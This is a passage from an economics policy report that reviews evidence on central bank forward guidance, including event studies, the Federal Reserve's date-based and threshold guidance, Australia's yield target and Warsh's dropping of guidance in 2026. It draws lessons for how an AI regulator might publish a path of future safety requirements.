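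An AI regulator would also find it harder than a central bank to make a promise recognisable. People can see that a promise departs from normal practice only if they know what normal practice is. Campbell and colleagues could estimate g from many years of rate decisions and forecasts. Between 1996 and 2007, the interest rate that markets expected about a year ahead typically differed from the rate implied by their estimated rule by only 0.09 percentage points. A new AI regulator has no such record, so it would have to describe h before anyone could tell which of its statements went beyond h.

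### When listeners disagree about what they heard

The Federal Reserve gave date-based guidance three times in 2011 and 2012, moving the date from mid-2013 to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019) studied how professional forecasters responded in a quarterly survey. They came to agree on interest rates one and two years ahead more closely than at any time since the survey first included those forecasts in the early 1980s, but they disagreed about why rates would be low.

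For each round, Andrade and colleagues called a forecaster an optimist if they revised both expected inflation and expected consumption growth by more than the average, and a pessimist if they revised both by less. The researchers then estimated how forecasters had linked the economy to interest rates before the crisis, and used this to work out how much each forecaster's new outlook would normally have changed their rate forecast.

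After the August 2011 announcement, the optimists' outlook would normally have raised their two-year rate forecast by 0.35 points. They lowered it by 0.41 points instead, so they seem to have expected the Federal Reserve to depart from its rule by about three quarters of a point. The pessimists lowered their forecast by 0.38 points, and their gloomier outlook accounts for 0.37 of that. In the equation's terms, the optimists attributed the low rates to a promised deviation and the pessimists to g. The share of forecasters who were optimists rose from 19% in that round to 36% after the last announcement, while the share who were pessimists fell from 29% to 24%.

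The evidence is limited because the groups are small and the survey rounds were about three months apart, so other news could have made some forecasters gloomier. The optimists' more cheerful outlook follows from how the researchers defined the group, so the informative finding is that their rate forecasts fell despite it. Before the dated announcements, optimists who raised their inflation forecasts also tended to raise their rate forecasts, even though the policy rate was already near zero. Afterwards, that relationship turned negative for optimists only, though the estimate is imprecise.

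Such disagreement can make a promise backfire. In Andrade and colleagues' model, a central bank promises to keep its interest rate at zero for some time after a slump ends. People who doubt that it will do so conclude that the slump will last that long, and they cut their spending. If there are few of them, the bank should promise a longer period, to get more spending from those who believe it. If there are many, each additional quarter of promised zero rates does harm, and even a bank that could keep its promise may do better not to make one.

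For AI, the effect of a misreading is less predictable. Suppose the regulator promises that developers will need secure storage for model weights from January 2029. A developer that takes this for a forecast may conclude that the date will slip if AI progress slows, and put off the work. Another may conclude that the regulator expects dangerous models by 2029, and start sooner. Developers can also mistake a forecast for a promise. If the regulator then changes the date for good reasons, they will think it broke its word.

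Evans argued for thresholds partly because of this problem. In remarks published by the Chicago Fed, he said most market analysts seemed to read the Federal Reserve's dates as forecasts. He wanted the Fed to keep its interest rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%, and thought this might convey a stronger commitment. A threshold would convey that commitment only if people knew the Fed would normally have raised rates earlier.

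Some audiences may not notice a promise. *Speaking of Inflation* (Granziera, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) studied speeches by Federal Reserve officials. When officials signalled rising inflationary pressure, both households and professional forecasters raised their inflation expectations, but only the professionals responded to statements about what the Federal Reserve intended to do. An AI developer's lawyers would probably notice that a regulator had bound itself, while the public might notice mainly that officials were worried.

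### Announcements as information about the world

Economists say an announcement has an information effect if it changes what people believe about the economy itself. In *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2013, last revised 2018), Nakamura and Steinsson looked for this effect by measuring how expected interest rates moved in the 30 minutes around each scheduled Federal Reserve announcement. They treated these movements as surprises about policy because markets had already taken account of earlier public news. Higher interest rates should slow the economy, but forecasters raised their growth forecasts in months when the surprise was towards higher rates.

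Nakamura and Steinsson argue that forecasters took the surprise as a sign that the Federal Reserve thought the economy was strong. In their model, about two thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates came from changed beliefs about the natural rate, and only one third from an actual tightening of policy. The Federal Reserve has almost no economic data that others lack, but it employs many economists to interpret it. Nakamura and Steinsson compare this with a Merrill Lynch analyst's 2007 downgrade of Countrywide, a mortgage lender whose shares fell 13% that day.

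Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, offer a simpler account. Suppose a strong jobs report comes out before a Federal Reserve meeting. In response, forecasters raise their growth forecasts and the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate. If markets had underestimated how strongly the Fed would react, the rise is a surprise. Growth forecasts and rate surprises then move together even though nobody has learned anything about the economy from the Fed.

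Bauer and Swanson tested this by adding the earlier public news to the statistical analysis, surveying the forecasters, and examining how financial markets reacted to announcements. In the working-paper version, they conclude that there is "little if any role" for an information effect. Older evidence supports this conclusion. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Fed Information Effect*, Swanson recalls a 2004 study in which forecasters revised their predictions of economic data after major data releases but not after Federal Reserve announcements.

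Bauer and Swanson's account seems more convincing for the Federal Reserve, because it explains the same pattern without assuming that the bank knows something others don't. It also weakens Andrade and colleagues' explanation of the pessimists, since some forecasters may have become more pessimistic because of public news in the same months.

But an AI regulator might know more than its audience. If it tests unreleased models or receives confidential incident reports, its announcements could contain information that investors and the public can't get elsewhere. Developers usually know their own models better than the regulator does, so they would learn more about their rivals' models than about their own. If the regulator relies on published test results, Bauer and Swanson's objection applies to it too. Surprises would then come mostly from people misjudging how it responds to public evidence,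 and it could reduce them by explaining how it responds.

### What a trigger reveals about danger

A published trigger reveals what the regulator worries about. Step 2 of the invented table, for example, depends on how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Readers will infer that the regulator considers the stated level of help dangerous and likely enough to plan for. Many will also take the backstop date of January 2029 as an estimate of when models will reach that level, even if officials chose the date to give data centres time to prepare.

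A developer may respond to a trigger by taking the danger more seriously, or by hurrying because it now thinks a rival is close. Investors could read the trigger as a warning of higher costs or as confirmation that the technology is about to become much more useful. If the path has a trigger for biology but none for hacking, some readers will assume that officials think hacking is less of a threat, when officials may only lack a good test for it.

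Announcing that a trigger has been met reveals more, because everyone, including people who want to cause harm, would learn that an existing model gives novices real help in a laboratory. During the notice period, thieves would know better what was worth stealing, and that it might still be poorly guarded. A buffer like the one Karnofsky proposes would reduce this risk, as would requiring the safeguard before announcing the result.

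Nakamura and Steinsson argue that a central bank usually does good by revealing bad news, because it can adjust its interest rate in response. They suggest that withholding the news may be better when the rate is at zero and the bank can no longer do this. An AI regulator that cannot yet impose safeguards faces a similar choice, but developers can still act on what it tells them. Staying silent about a danger would hide it from people who might exploit it, but also from developers who could have started work on a defence.

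## Did central bank guidance change expectations and behaviour?

Bond traders change their minds about future interest rates within minutes of a central bank's statement. Economists have found it much harder to show that guidance changes what everyone else does, and the effects they have measured are far smaller than standard models predict.

### How an event study works

On 28 January 2004 the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged, as traders had fully expected. But it replaced a phrase about keeping rates low for "a considerable period" with one saying it could be "patient" about raising them. Within half an hour, the yields on two-year and five-year US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) jumped by 0.20 and 0.25 percentage points. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, 2005) found no larger jump around any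 Federal Reserve announcement in fourteen years of bond data.

They measured how prices moved from ten minutes before each announcement to twenty minutes after it, as Nakamura and Steinsson later did. This method, called an event study, assumes that nothing else important happened in that half hour. They measured surprises with federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the average policy rate in a given month. In June 2003, for example, the Federal Reserve cut its rate by a quarter of a point when many traders had expected half a point, so the cut counts as a surprise tightening of 0.13 points.

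The window has to be short because traders and central banks respond to the same news. On 4 September 1992, a very weak jobs report came out at 8.30 a.m., and three hours later traders learned that the Federal Reserve had cut its rate. The cut looks like a surprise of 0.22 percentage points when measured over the whole day, but the surprise is zero in the half-hour window because traders already expected the cut after the jobs report.

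To separate the effects of words from those of actions, Gürkaynak and colleagues studied how expected interest rates over the following year changed around 138 announcements. They found that two independent factors could explain the changes, but one could not. They defined the first as the surprise in the current rate, and the second, which they called the path factor, as whatever moved expected future rates without changing the current one. Nine of the ten largest movements in the path factor came on days when the Federal Reserve issued a statement. The path factor accounted for about three quarters of the explainable movement in five-year yields and nine tenths in ten-year yields.

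Sometimes traders reacted because the wording had not changed. In October 2003 the Federal Reserve kept the phrase "considerable period", and traders pushed back the date when they expected rates to rise. A regulator that has published a path of AI rules should likewise expect developers who are waiting for a revision to react if the path stays the same.

Statements move bond prices because traders expect action to follow, so Gürkaynak and colleagues don't claim that statements are a separate tool. Their method misses guidance that traders had already anticipated, and it can't show whether traders took a statement as a forecast or a promise. A change in bond yields is also only the first step towards a change in what firms and households do.

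### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to conditions

After cutting its rate almost to zero in December 2008, the Federal Reserve said that rates would stay exceptionally low for "some time", which it changed to an "extended period" in March 2009. In August 2011 it gave a date, saying that economic conditions were likely to warrant such rates "at least through mid-2013" (CNNMoney, *Read the Fed statement*, 2011).

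Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, estimated how this announcement and the two that later moved the date changed professional forecasters' expectations. The forecasters were surveyed only once a month, so changes in their forecasts could not be measured over a half-hour window. In a 2015 draft, Del Negro and colleagues instead estimated how much of each month's change came from economic news and movements in asset prices, and attributed the rest to the announcement. They call the assumptions behind this "admittedly heroic". The growth column below shows their estimates for the quarter of each announcement, except for September 2012, where it shows the following quarter.

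| Announcement | New date | Ten-year government bond yield, over two days | Forecast of economic growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2011 | Mid-2013 | Fell 0.23 points | Fell about 0.6 points |
| January 2012 | Late 2014 | Fell 0.12 points | No effect |
| September 2012 | Mid-2015 | Rose 0.11 points | Rose about 1 point |

Guidance that stimulates the economy should raise growth forecasts, and only the September 2012 announcement did. Forecasts are estimated to have fallen after the August 2011 announcement, though the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. The accompanying text may explain a fall. In its *FOMC statement* (2011), the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee began by saying that growth had been "considerably slower" than expected. Yields on the riskiest corporate bonds then rose, perhaps because lenders had become more worried about defaults.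 In September 2012 the committee was more cheerful, and said that policy would stay loose for a considerable time after the recovery had strengthened. Del Negro and colleagues conclude that forecasters took the August 2011 announcement as a gloomy forecast and the September 2012 one as a commitment.

September 2012 is hard to interpret, though, because the Federal Reserve also announced that it would buy $40 billion of mortgage-backed bonds a month. Del Negro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of guidance from those of bond purchases by comparing the wording and policies in all the Federal Reserve's statements from mid-2008 to early 2015. On average, dated guidance lowered the short-term interest rate that forecasters expected a year later by about 0.15 percentage points, and raised their forecasts of growth and inflation by about 0.3 percentage points each. These estimates are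 imprecise and rest on only three dated announcements.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve's policy committee replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as three things held: unemployment was above 6.5%, its inflation projection for one to two years ahead was no more than half a point above its 2% goal, and longer-term inflation expectations were "well anchored". Economists call this the Evans rule, after Charles Evans, who had argued for such thresholds. The committee said it viewed the thresholds as consistent with its earlier date, so it was not announcing looser policy. But the expected date of the first increase could now change with the economy without a new announcement.

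"At least as long as" ruled out an early increase, but unlike the triggers in the invented table of AI requirements, the thresholds did not commit the committee to act, so it did not have to raise rates once unemployment reached 6.5%. In 2014 unemployment fell below that level, but the committee left rates unchanged, and in March it dropped the thresholds from its statement. It had kept to the literal wording of its guidance, but many people thought it had departed from it, according to *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues, 2019). An AI regulator could cause the same confusion if it wrote that it would not require audits "at least until" models passed a test, because developers would probably expect audits to start as soon as models passed.

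### Dates, conditions and vague statements compared

The same paper by Ehrmann and colleagues contains the most direct comparison of the types of guidance. It covers six central banks between 2000 and 2016, at times when their policy rates were at or below 1%. If traders are sure what a central bank will do for the next two years, a surprising jobs report should barely move the yield on a two-year bond, so Ehrmann and colleagues measured how far two-year yields moved in the two hours around 4,919 economic data releases. They also measured how much professional forecasters disagreed about short-term interest rates three months ahead, using the gap between the top and bottom tenths of forecasts.

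| Guidance in force | Movement in two-year yield after a surprise of typical size (hundredths of a point) | Disagreement among forecasters (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Open-ended, such as "for an extended period" | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Tied to a condition | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Tied to a date more than 18 months away | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Tied to a date 18 months away or less | 0.94 | 0.14 |

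Guidance tied to conditions or to distant dates made yields much less sensitive to news and reduced disagreement. Open-ended guidance had no detectable effect on either. Ehrmann and colleagues also cite a 2017 survey in which heads of central banks liked open-ended guidance best, while academics preferred conditions by a wide margin. Open-ended guidance is almost impossible to break, which is probably why central bankers like it and why traders learned so little from it.

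Oddly, guidance with a near date makes bond yields more sensitive to news. When a central bank says that rates will stay put for nine months, the sensitivity doubles. The drop in disagreement under near dates is too uncertain to count as an effect. Ehrmann and colleagues explain the greater sensitivity with a model in which traders learn partly from each other through market prices. Each trader has some private information about the economy, which enters the price when they buy and sell. When the central bank makes an announcement, traders give their own information less weight, so the price contains less of it. A strong announcement more than makes up for this loss, but a weak one can leave traders less certain than before, so they react more to the next piece of public data.

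There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Most of the evidence on distant dates comes from the United States, where the date was on average 843 days away, compared with 247 to 383 days in Canada, Sweden and the euro area, so the difference could be between the Federal Reserve and other central banks rather than between distant and near dates. In a longer sample, near dates no longer raised sensitivity when the central bank was also buying bonds. In *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”*, Campbell (2019) praises the international evidence but urges caution about this finding.

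The explanation depends on a market price that pools what traders know. AI developers have no such price, so it doesn't carry over to them directly, but they do learn from one another. If a regulator names a date for secure storage of model weights, a developer may stop researching for itself when thieves will become a serious threat. Rivals that would have noticed its early spending then lose that evidence. A vague or short-lived announcement could therefore do some harm, but this is speculation.

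Under the Evans rule, traders had more reason to watch unemployment and less reason to watch other data. A conditional path for AI should similarly make developers pay more attention to results on the tests it names and less to ministers' speeches. A yield that never moves would be a bad sign under conditional guidance, because the expected date of a rate change should shift when the relevant evidence does.

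### Would the old rule have done better?

Guidance can change expectations and still be bad policy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) examines how the US economy would have fared from 2009 to 2014 if the Federal Reserve had made no promises and had followed its pre-crisis reaction function as closely as it could without cutting interest rates below zero.

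Nobody can observe that economy, so they simulated it. They first estimated a model on data from 1993 to 2008. Then they used futures prices reaching ten quarters ahead to work out how far traders expected the Federal Reserve to depart from its old rule. Finally, they removed those departures from the model and left every other shock unchanged.

In the simulation, the recession was shallower and inflation stayed closer to its target in the first years after the crisis under the old rule alone than under the Federal Reserve's actual guidance. From late 2011, after the first announcement that included a date, the guidance appears to have raised economic activity and brought inflation closer to the target.

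Early promises of low rates could do worse than no promises in the simulation because Campbell and colleagues measured guidance as traders understood it, not necessarily as the committee intended it. In 2009 and 2010, traders probably still expected rates to rise sooner than the old rule implied, despite phrases like "extended period". That would fit the finding by Ehrmann and colleagues that open-ended guidance has no detectable effect. However, the two studies do not independently confirm each other, since both draw heavily on the Federal Reserve's experience in the same few years. The simulation also depends on a kind of model that has a poor record on guidance.

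### The forward guidance puzzle

In September 2012 commentators were discussing whether the Federal Reserve would promise to keep its rate near zero until mid-2015. Del Negro and colleagues put that promise into a model that economists at the New York Fed used for forecasting. In the model, the promise lowered the interest rate expected at the end of 2014 only slightly, from 0.40% to 0.25%, but raised the forecast of economic growth in 2013 from 2.2% to 4.9%. The model also predicted that the economy would grow at an annual rate of almost 9% in the quarter after the announcement.

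In the published version of their paper, Del Negro and colleagues find that central bank guidance raised expected output and inflation, but by less than standard models imply. The effect was 28 times smaller for expected output and 8 times smaller for expected inflation. They call this gap the forward guidance puzzle.

The problem comes from the spending equation that Eggertsson and Woodford used, in which output depends on the sum of all future interest rates. Every quarter in that sum has the same weight, so a rate cut due in five years raises spending today by as much as a cut today. *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited* (McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2016) gives the example of a central bank that promises to lower the inflation-adjusted interest rate by one point for a single quarter, five years from now. If σ, the strength of spending's response to interest rates, is 1, output rises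 by 1% immediately and stays there for five years.

Inflation makes things worse. In the standard model, firms set prices with an eye to all future demand, and each quarter counts about 1% less than the one before. Today's inflation therefore depends on the sum

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 18,

with one term for each of the twenty quarters of extra output. The distant promise raises inflation today about 18 times as much as an equal cut today would. If the policy rate is stuck at zero, the extra inflation also makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, which raises spending again.

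McKay and colleagues think the error lies in how the model treats households. Many people may hit a borrowing limit within five years, and interest rates after that point don't affect what they can spend now. Others keep savings in case they lose income, and don't want to spend those savings in response to a distant rate cut. When McKay and colleagues built both features into a model, a promise about rates five years ahead had about 40% of the effect it has in the standard model. A promise about rates ten years ahead had almost no effect on current output.

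The economist Iván Werning challenged this explanation by showing that such limits need not weaken guidance. If everyone's income, assets and borrowing limits rise in proportion when the economy grows, a promise can be as powerful as in the standard model. McKay and colleagues reply that in their model the extra income goes disproportionately to people with high incomes, and that incomes rise relative to assets.

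Del Negro and colleagues offer a related solution. They assume that people have a constant chance of dying and being replaced, so the economy gives the distant future less weight. Other economists assume that firms set prices using old information, or that people reason imperfectly about the future or don't fully believe the central bank. Several of these explanations could be true together, and the evidence doesn't yet show how much each contributes.

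The choice between these explanations matters to a regulator. A stronger commitment device would help if guidance is weak because people doubt it. But if distant events count for little in today's decisions, even a fully believed promise about 2031 would change little in 2027. An AI developer that may run out of money or fall behind its rivals within two years is like a household near its borrowing limit. It may fully believe step 3 in the invented table and still spend nothing on it yet. Step 2 is closer, and secure data centres take so long to build that the developer has to decide soon.

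### Households, firms and AI developers

Almost all these measurements concern people whose job is to follow the central bank. Households seem to take in much less. In Granziera and colleagues' study of speeches, described earlier, households did not respond to officials' statements about future policy.

Guidance can affect households and firms that have never heard of it. If traders expect low rates, mortgages and business loans become cheaper, and a family may buy a house without knowing why borrowing costs fell. But in Eggertsson and Woodford's example, guidance also works because people expect a future boom and higher prices, which requires them to notice the promise or its consequences. If most households and many firms don't, that part of the effect will be weak. This could account for some of the gap between standard models and the real economy, but the forecasting surveys can't show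 whether it does, because they cover professional forecasters, who do notice guidance.

AI regulation has no equivalent of the mortgage rate. A published path would not automatically change a price that every AI company pays, so companies would have to read it. This is hardly an obstacle for the handful of largest developers, which employ lawyers and policy staff and would lose a great deal of money if a requirement delayed a major release. They are much more like bond traders than households in how closely they follow official wording. Smaller companies that adapt other firms' models may be closer to households, and might first hear of a rule when a customer or supplier asks about it.

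An AI regulator would have much more trouble than a central bank finding out whether its path had worked. Share prices are little help, since several leading developers are private or belong to companies with many other businesses. The regulator could ask developers in confidence, just before and just after publication, when they expect each step to apply and how much they have budgeted for it. But a developer loses nothing by giving a misleading answer, unlike a trader, who loses money by misjudging the Federal Reserve. A developer that wants a later date also has a reason to report that it won't be ready.

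Spending is harder to fake, so the regulator could look at contracts for secure data centres, the number of security engineers hired, or bookings with outside testing firms. Any effect would take months to appear, and in that time new models would come out, rivals would change their plans, and a government might fall. The regulator would then struggle to tell whether its published path had caused the change in spending. Gürkaynak and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at only the half hour around each announcement.

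## Why have central banks regretted or abandoned guidance?

Guidance can embarrass a central bank even when it changes what people expect. The Bank of England replaced its first numerical guidance after six months. The Reserve Bank of Australia raised its interest rate at least 20 months before the date it had given. The Federal Reserve kept its rate near zero while US inflation climbed to 7%.

### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

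In August 2013 the Bank of England's rate-setting committee said it did not intend to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment, then about 8%, had fallen to 7%. According to the Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013), the committee chose unemployment because it is less volatile than some other measures of activity, statisticians seldom revise it much, and most people understand it.

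The committee attached three exceptions, which it called knockouts. The guidance would lapse if inflation looked more likely than not to be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months, if longer-term inflation expectations drifted away from the 2% target, or if a separate committee judged that low rates were endangering the financial system. It called 7% a "threshold" rather than a "trigger" because the committee would reconsider its rate at that point but not automatically raise it.

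Unemployment then fell much faster than the committee expected, to 7.6% in the three months to September and 7.1% in the three months to November. Outside forecasters were surprised too. According to the minutes of the committee's January meeting (Bank of England, 2014), economists in a Reuters survey expected unemployment to reach 7% in February 2015. By the end of January they expected it within weeks. The economy was growing but output per worker was not, so firms had to hire more people to produce more.

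The committee still didn't want to raise its rate. It estimated in the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (February 2014) that the economy had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of output. About half of this was unemployment, which the committee thought could fall to between 6% and 6.5%. Most of the rest was people with jobs who wanted longer hours, and the unemployment rate doesn't include them. Inflation had also dropped to 2%.

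So the committee replaced the threshold with a description of its plans. It would try to use up the spare capacity over two to three years, and it expected any rate rises to be gradual and to end well below the 5% that had been normal before the crisis. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, but spare capacity is an estimate, so the public could no longer check the condition for itself.

The Bank of England did not call this a failure, and it has a fair case. It never raised its rate early, and forecasters seem to have understood that 7% unemployment was not a trigger. They brought forward their forecast of when unemployment would reach 7% by about 18 months, but their forecast of the first rate increase by only six months.

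Firms noticed the guidance as well. In two surveys, 75% and 90% of companies picked it out from a list, and almost half said it had led them to expect low rates for longer. More firms said it had encouraged them to invest than said the opposite. Only about a fifth of households could identify it. This evidence is weak because the firms chose whether to reply and were explaining their own motives, but it concerns spending decisions and not just bond prices.

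The guidance was weak because the 7% unemployment threshold soon stopped reflecting what the committee cared about. The Bank of England did not raise its rate until November 2017, when unemployment was a little over 4%. For more than three years, firms could learn almost nothing from the threshold about when borrowing would become more expensive.

### Australia's "2024 at the earliest"

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its policy rate to 0.25%. It gave state-contingent guidance, with no date, that it would not raise the rate until it was making progress towards full employment and was confident that inflation would stay within its 2% to 3% target range.

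The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* explains how the bank's conditional guidance came to include a date. The bank used its economic forecast to estimate when its condition for raising rates would probably be met, and told the public. In November 2020 it said it did not expect to raise its rate for at least three years. In February 2021 it said it did not expect to meet the conditions "until 2024 at the earliest". When a reporter asked that month about the bank's "pledge", the governor, Philip Lowe, replied, "I haven't pledged anything."

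The guidance was Delphic in its wording, but the bank also backed it with a policy called the yield target, under which it stood ready to buy enough government bonds to hold the yield on a chosen bond near a set level. From October 2020 the chosen bond was one maturing in April 2024, and from November the level was 0.1%. Investors will accept 0.1% a year until April 2024 only if they expect the policy rate to stay near zero for most of that time. The target therefore worked rather like a commitment to that date, although the bank said it had not promised it.

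For months the bank hardly needed to buy anything, because investors shared its view of the economy. Then, on 27 October 2021, new figures showed prices had risen 3% over the year. The bank normally announced bond purchases at 11.15 a.m., but according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target*, it announced none of the target bond on the Thursday or the Friday. Investors concluded that it was giving up the target, and the yield rose from 0.24% to 0.77% by Friday evening. Lowe later said he had to choose between waiting a few days for the board to meet and defending a target "that was losing credibility". The board ended the target on 2 November.

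In May 2022 the Reserve Bank of Australia raised its policy rate. Many people thought it had broken a promise, and the bank accepts that this considerably damaged its reputation.

The bank's reviews are unusually frank about its earlier chances to stop. In September 2020 it could have kept the target on a bond maturing in April 2023 instead of moving it to one maturing a year later. It could have taken rising yields in early 2021 as a warning. In July 2021 senior staff discussed ending the target and recognised that ending it early would avoid a forced exit later. The board kept the target because inflation was still below the goal and the pandemic might get worse.

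The board had reasoned that the bank would have few tools left if the economy did badly, but could adjust its policy if the economy did well. Adjusting had become difficult, however, because investors would have stopped believing in the target if the bank had withdrawn its "2024" guidance while still defending a bond that matured in April 2024. The board also considered saying more about how uncertain its forecast was, but held back partly because it feared this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect.

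The guidance did have benefits. The yield on three-year bonds fell 0.24 percentage points on the day the bank announced its pandemic measures, and banks cut their fixed mortgage rates well below their variable rates for the first time. The bank can't say how much of this came from guidance, because it announced the yield target and cheap loans to banks at the same time.

The independent RBA Review (2023), commissioned by the treasurer, was more critical. It found that the bank had paid too little attention to the risk of high inflation, Investor Daily reported. It also suggested that the yield target and the guidance might have made the bank less open to early signs of rising prices.

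The bank still gives some guidance, but it now prefers short-term, general statements without dates, and it continues to explain how it responds to the economy. If its rate is near zero again, it may return to stronger guidance, with simple conditions and at most a short time frame.

### The Federal Reserve in 2020 and 2021

The Federal Reserve publishes a chart called the dot plot, in which each policymaker anonymously marks the interest rate they think will be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. In mid-2020, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the median policymaker expected no rate increase until after 2022. In early 2021, the median policymaker expected none until after 2023.

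The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate in March 2022. Consumer prices had already risen 7% in the year to December 2021, and they rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. By the end of 2022 the rate was above 4%.

The policy statement had also contained conditions. From September 2020 the rate-setting committee expected to keep its rate near zero until employment was as high as it could sustainably be and inflation had reached 2% and was on course to run moderately above that for some time. Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2021, but both conditions had to hold and the committee thought employment was still too low, so the guidance still implied keeping the rate near zero.

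In its 2020 statement, the committee said in general terms that it would adjust policy if risks emerged, but it gave no inflation rate at which the guidance would lapse. The Evans rule of 2012 and the Bank of England's guidance had both included such a limit for projected inflation. Since the committee wanted inflation somewhat above 2%, outsiders could not easily tell in mid-2021 whether it was keeping its word or making a mistake.

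It is hard to say how much harm this did. Supply disruptions and, from February 2022, the war in Ukraine raised prices in many countries, and an earlier rate increase would not have prevented either. Other central banks made similar forecasting errors. In February 2022, Sweden's central bank still forecast its first increase for 2024, but it raised its rate less than three months later. Guidance probably made the Federal Reserve slower to respond to inflation, but did not cause most of it.

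The Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy review did little to settle the question. The Fed dropped its aim of making up for low inflation with a period of inflation above 2%, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that the Fed never seriously re-examined how it communicates its decisions.

### Warsh drops the guidance

Kevin Warsh chaired his first rate-setting meeting in June 2026. The committee left its rate at 3.5% to 3.75% and removed all forward guidance from its policy statement, which shrank from 341 words to 130 by investingLive's (2026) count. Warsh also declined to submit his own rate projection for the dot plot, although he encouraged his colleagues to submit theirs.

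His main objection is that guidance such as the dot plot holds the bank to a predetermined course when it should be reacting to events (Fortune, 2026). A policymaker who has just forecast two years of low rates has to explain an early increase as a change of mind, and may wait for stronger evidence before voting for one. The events of 2021 fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one, that policymakers sincerely believed inflation would soon fall.

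Warsh's account of the June meeting weakens the argument. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), he joked that his colleagues had filled in their dots with pencils that had "big erasers", and said they did not feel bound by those projections even six days later. If so, the dots did not restrict them much. But the public may still treat the dots as a plan. Nine of the 18 policymakers who submitted projections expected a rate increase by the end of the year, and a reporter pointed out that markets had taken this as forward guidance.

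By Warsh's account, his colleagues all agreed to drop guidance from the June statement, but some did so only because they thought it unsuitable at the time, while others thought the bank should never give it. He said some also thought the projections were fine as they were. In July, Warsh found support among European Central Bank leaders, according to The New York Sun's *Warsh Finds Support From European Central Bank Leaders on Ending Forward Guidance* (2026).

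His colleagues therefore defended transparency only mildly, at least in public, and outsiders made the stronger case. George Pearkes, an investment strategist, told the Associated Press that guidance had calmed markets and lowered borrowing costs, and that mortgage rates might be a quarter of a percentage point higher without it (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Rugaber also recalls February 1994, when the Federal Reserve issued its first post-meeting statement to announce its first rate increase in five years. Investors had not expected the increase, and the Dow Jones share index fell 2.4% that day.

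The economics website Money and Banking argues that the bank should publish more. It proposes printing each policymaker's rate forecast next to that person's forecasts for inflation, unemployment and growth. Readers could then see that someone expected a 4% rate because they also expected 3% inflation. If inflation came in at 2%, a lower rate would not look like a broken promise.

Warsh has moved away from explaining how he would make decisions. When a reporter asked about his reaction function and the conditions under which the bank should act, he warned that his answer would be "very unsatisfactory" and spoke instead about earning credibility by meeting the inflation target. After its failure, the Australian bank stopped giving distant dates, but it still explains how it makes decisions.

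Warsh also set up five task forces, including one on communications, and hoped that most would finish by the end of 2026. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) named the leaders of the communications group: Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former head of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. The group will report to the rate-setting committee, which makes the decisions. It appears not to have published any conclusions by early December 2026. In mid-November Kotok (2026), in *The Fed*, was still introducing a guest article on the task forces' "potential value".

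### Can a public signal make people worse informed?

Warsh also argues that guidance can reduce what a central bank learns from markets. He told reporters that market prices are probably the most important information a central banker has. If traders spend their time working out what the bank will do, prices mostly reflect the bank's own views.

Since Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published *Social Value of Public Information* in 2002, economists have worried that people may rely too heavily on public announcements. In the paper's model, each person tries to guess an unknown fact, such as the future strength of the economy, and also wants to act as others do. Everyone has some private information and hears the same public announcement. From the announcement, each person learns something about the economy and about what everyone else has heard. People who want to match others therefore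 give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, so an inaccurate announcement pushes all their guesses off in the same direction.

Let A be the precision of the announcement (one divided by the variance of its error), B the precision of each person's private information, and r, between 0 and 1, the importance of matching others. People then give the announcement a weight of

A / (A + (1 − r)B).

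If they cared only about the truth, the weight would be A / (A + B). In the model, matching others brings society as a whole no benefit, so Morris and Shin judge the result by how far people's actions are from the truth. The average squared error is

(A + (1 − r)²B) / (A + (1 − r)B)².

The following table sets B at 1 and r at 0.75, so people care a lot about matching.

| Precision of the announcement | Weight people give it | Weight its accuracy justifies | Average squared error |
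| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No announcement | – | – | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 33% | 11% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0.68 |

A very imprecise announcement makes people's errors a third larger than silence would. An announcement half as precise as people's private information neither helps nor harms, and one equally precise is clearly better than silence, even though people still rely on it too much.

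In a 2006 reply, the monetary economist Lars Svensson accepted the mathematics but argued that the model favours transparency. In the model, making an announcement slightly more precise can do harm only if people care more about matching others than about the truth, and if the announcement is less than one eighth as precise as each person's own information. Svensson thought it very unlikely that a central bank, with its large research staff, would know so much less than a typical individual. The model also implies that an announcement at least as precise as private information is always better than none, however much people want to match one another.

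His reply is convincing for the model, but the model does not cover Warsh's worry, because nobody in it learns from market prices. Ehrmann and colleagues' explanation for the effect of near dates comes closer to covering it. In their model, traders who rely on an announcement put less of their own information into prices.

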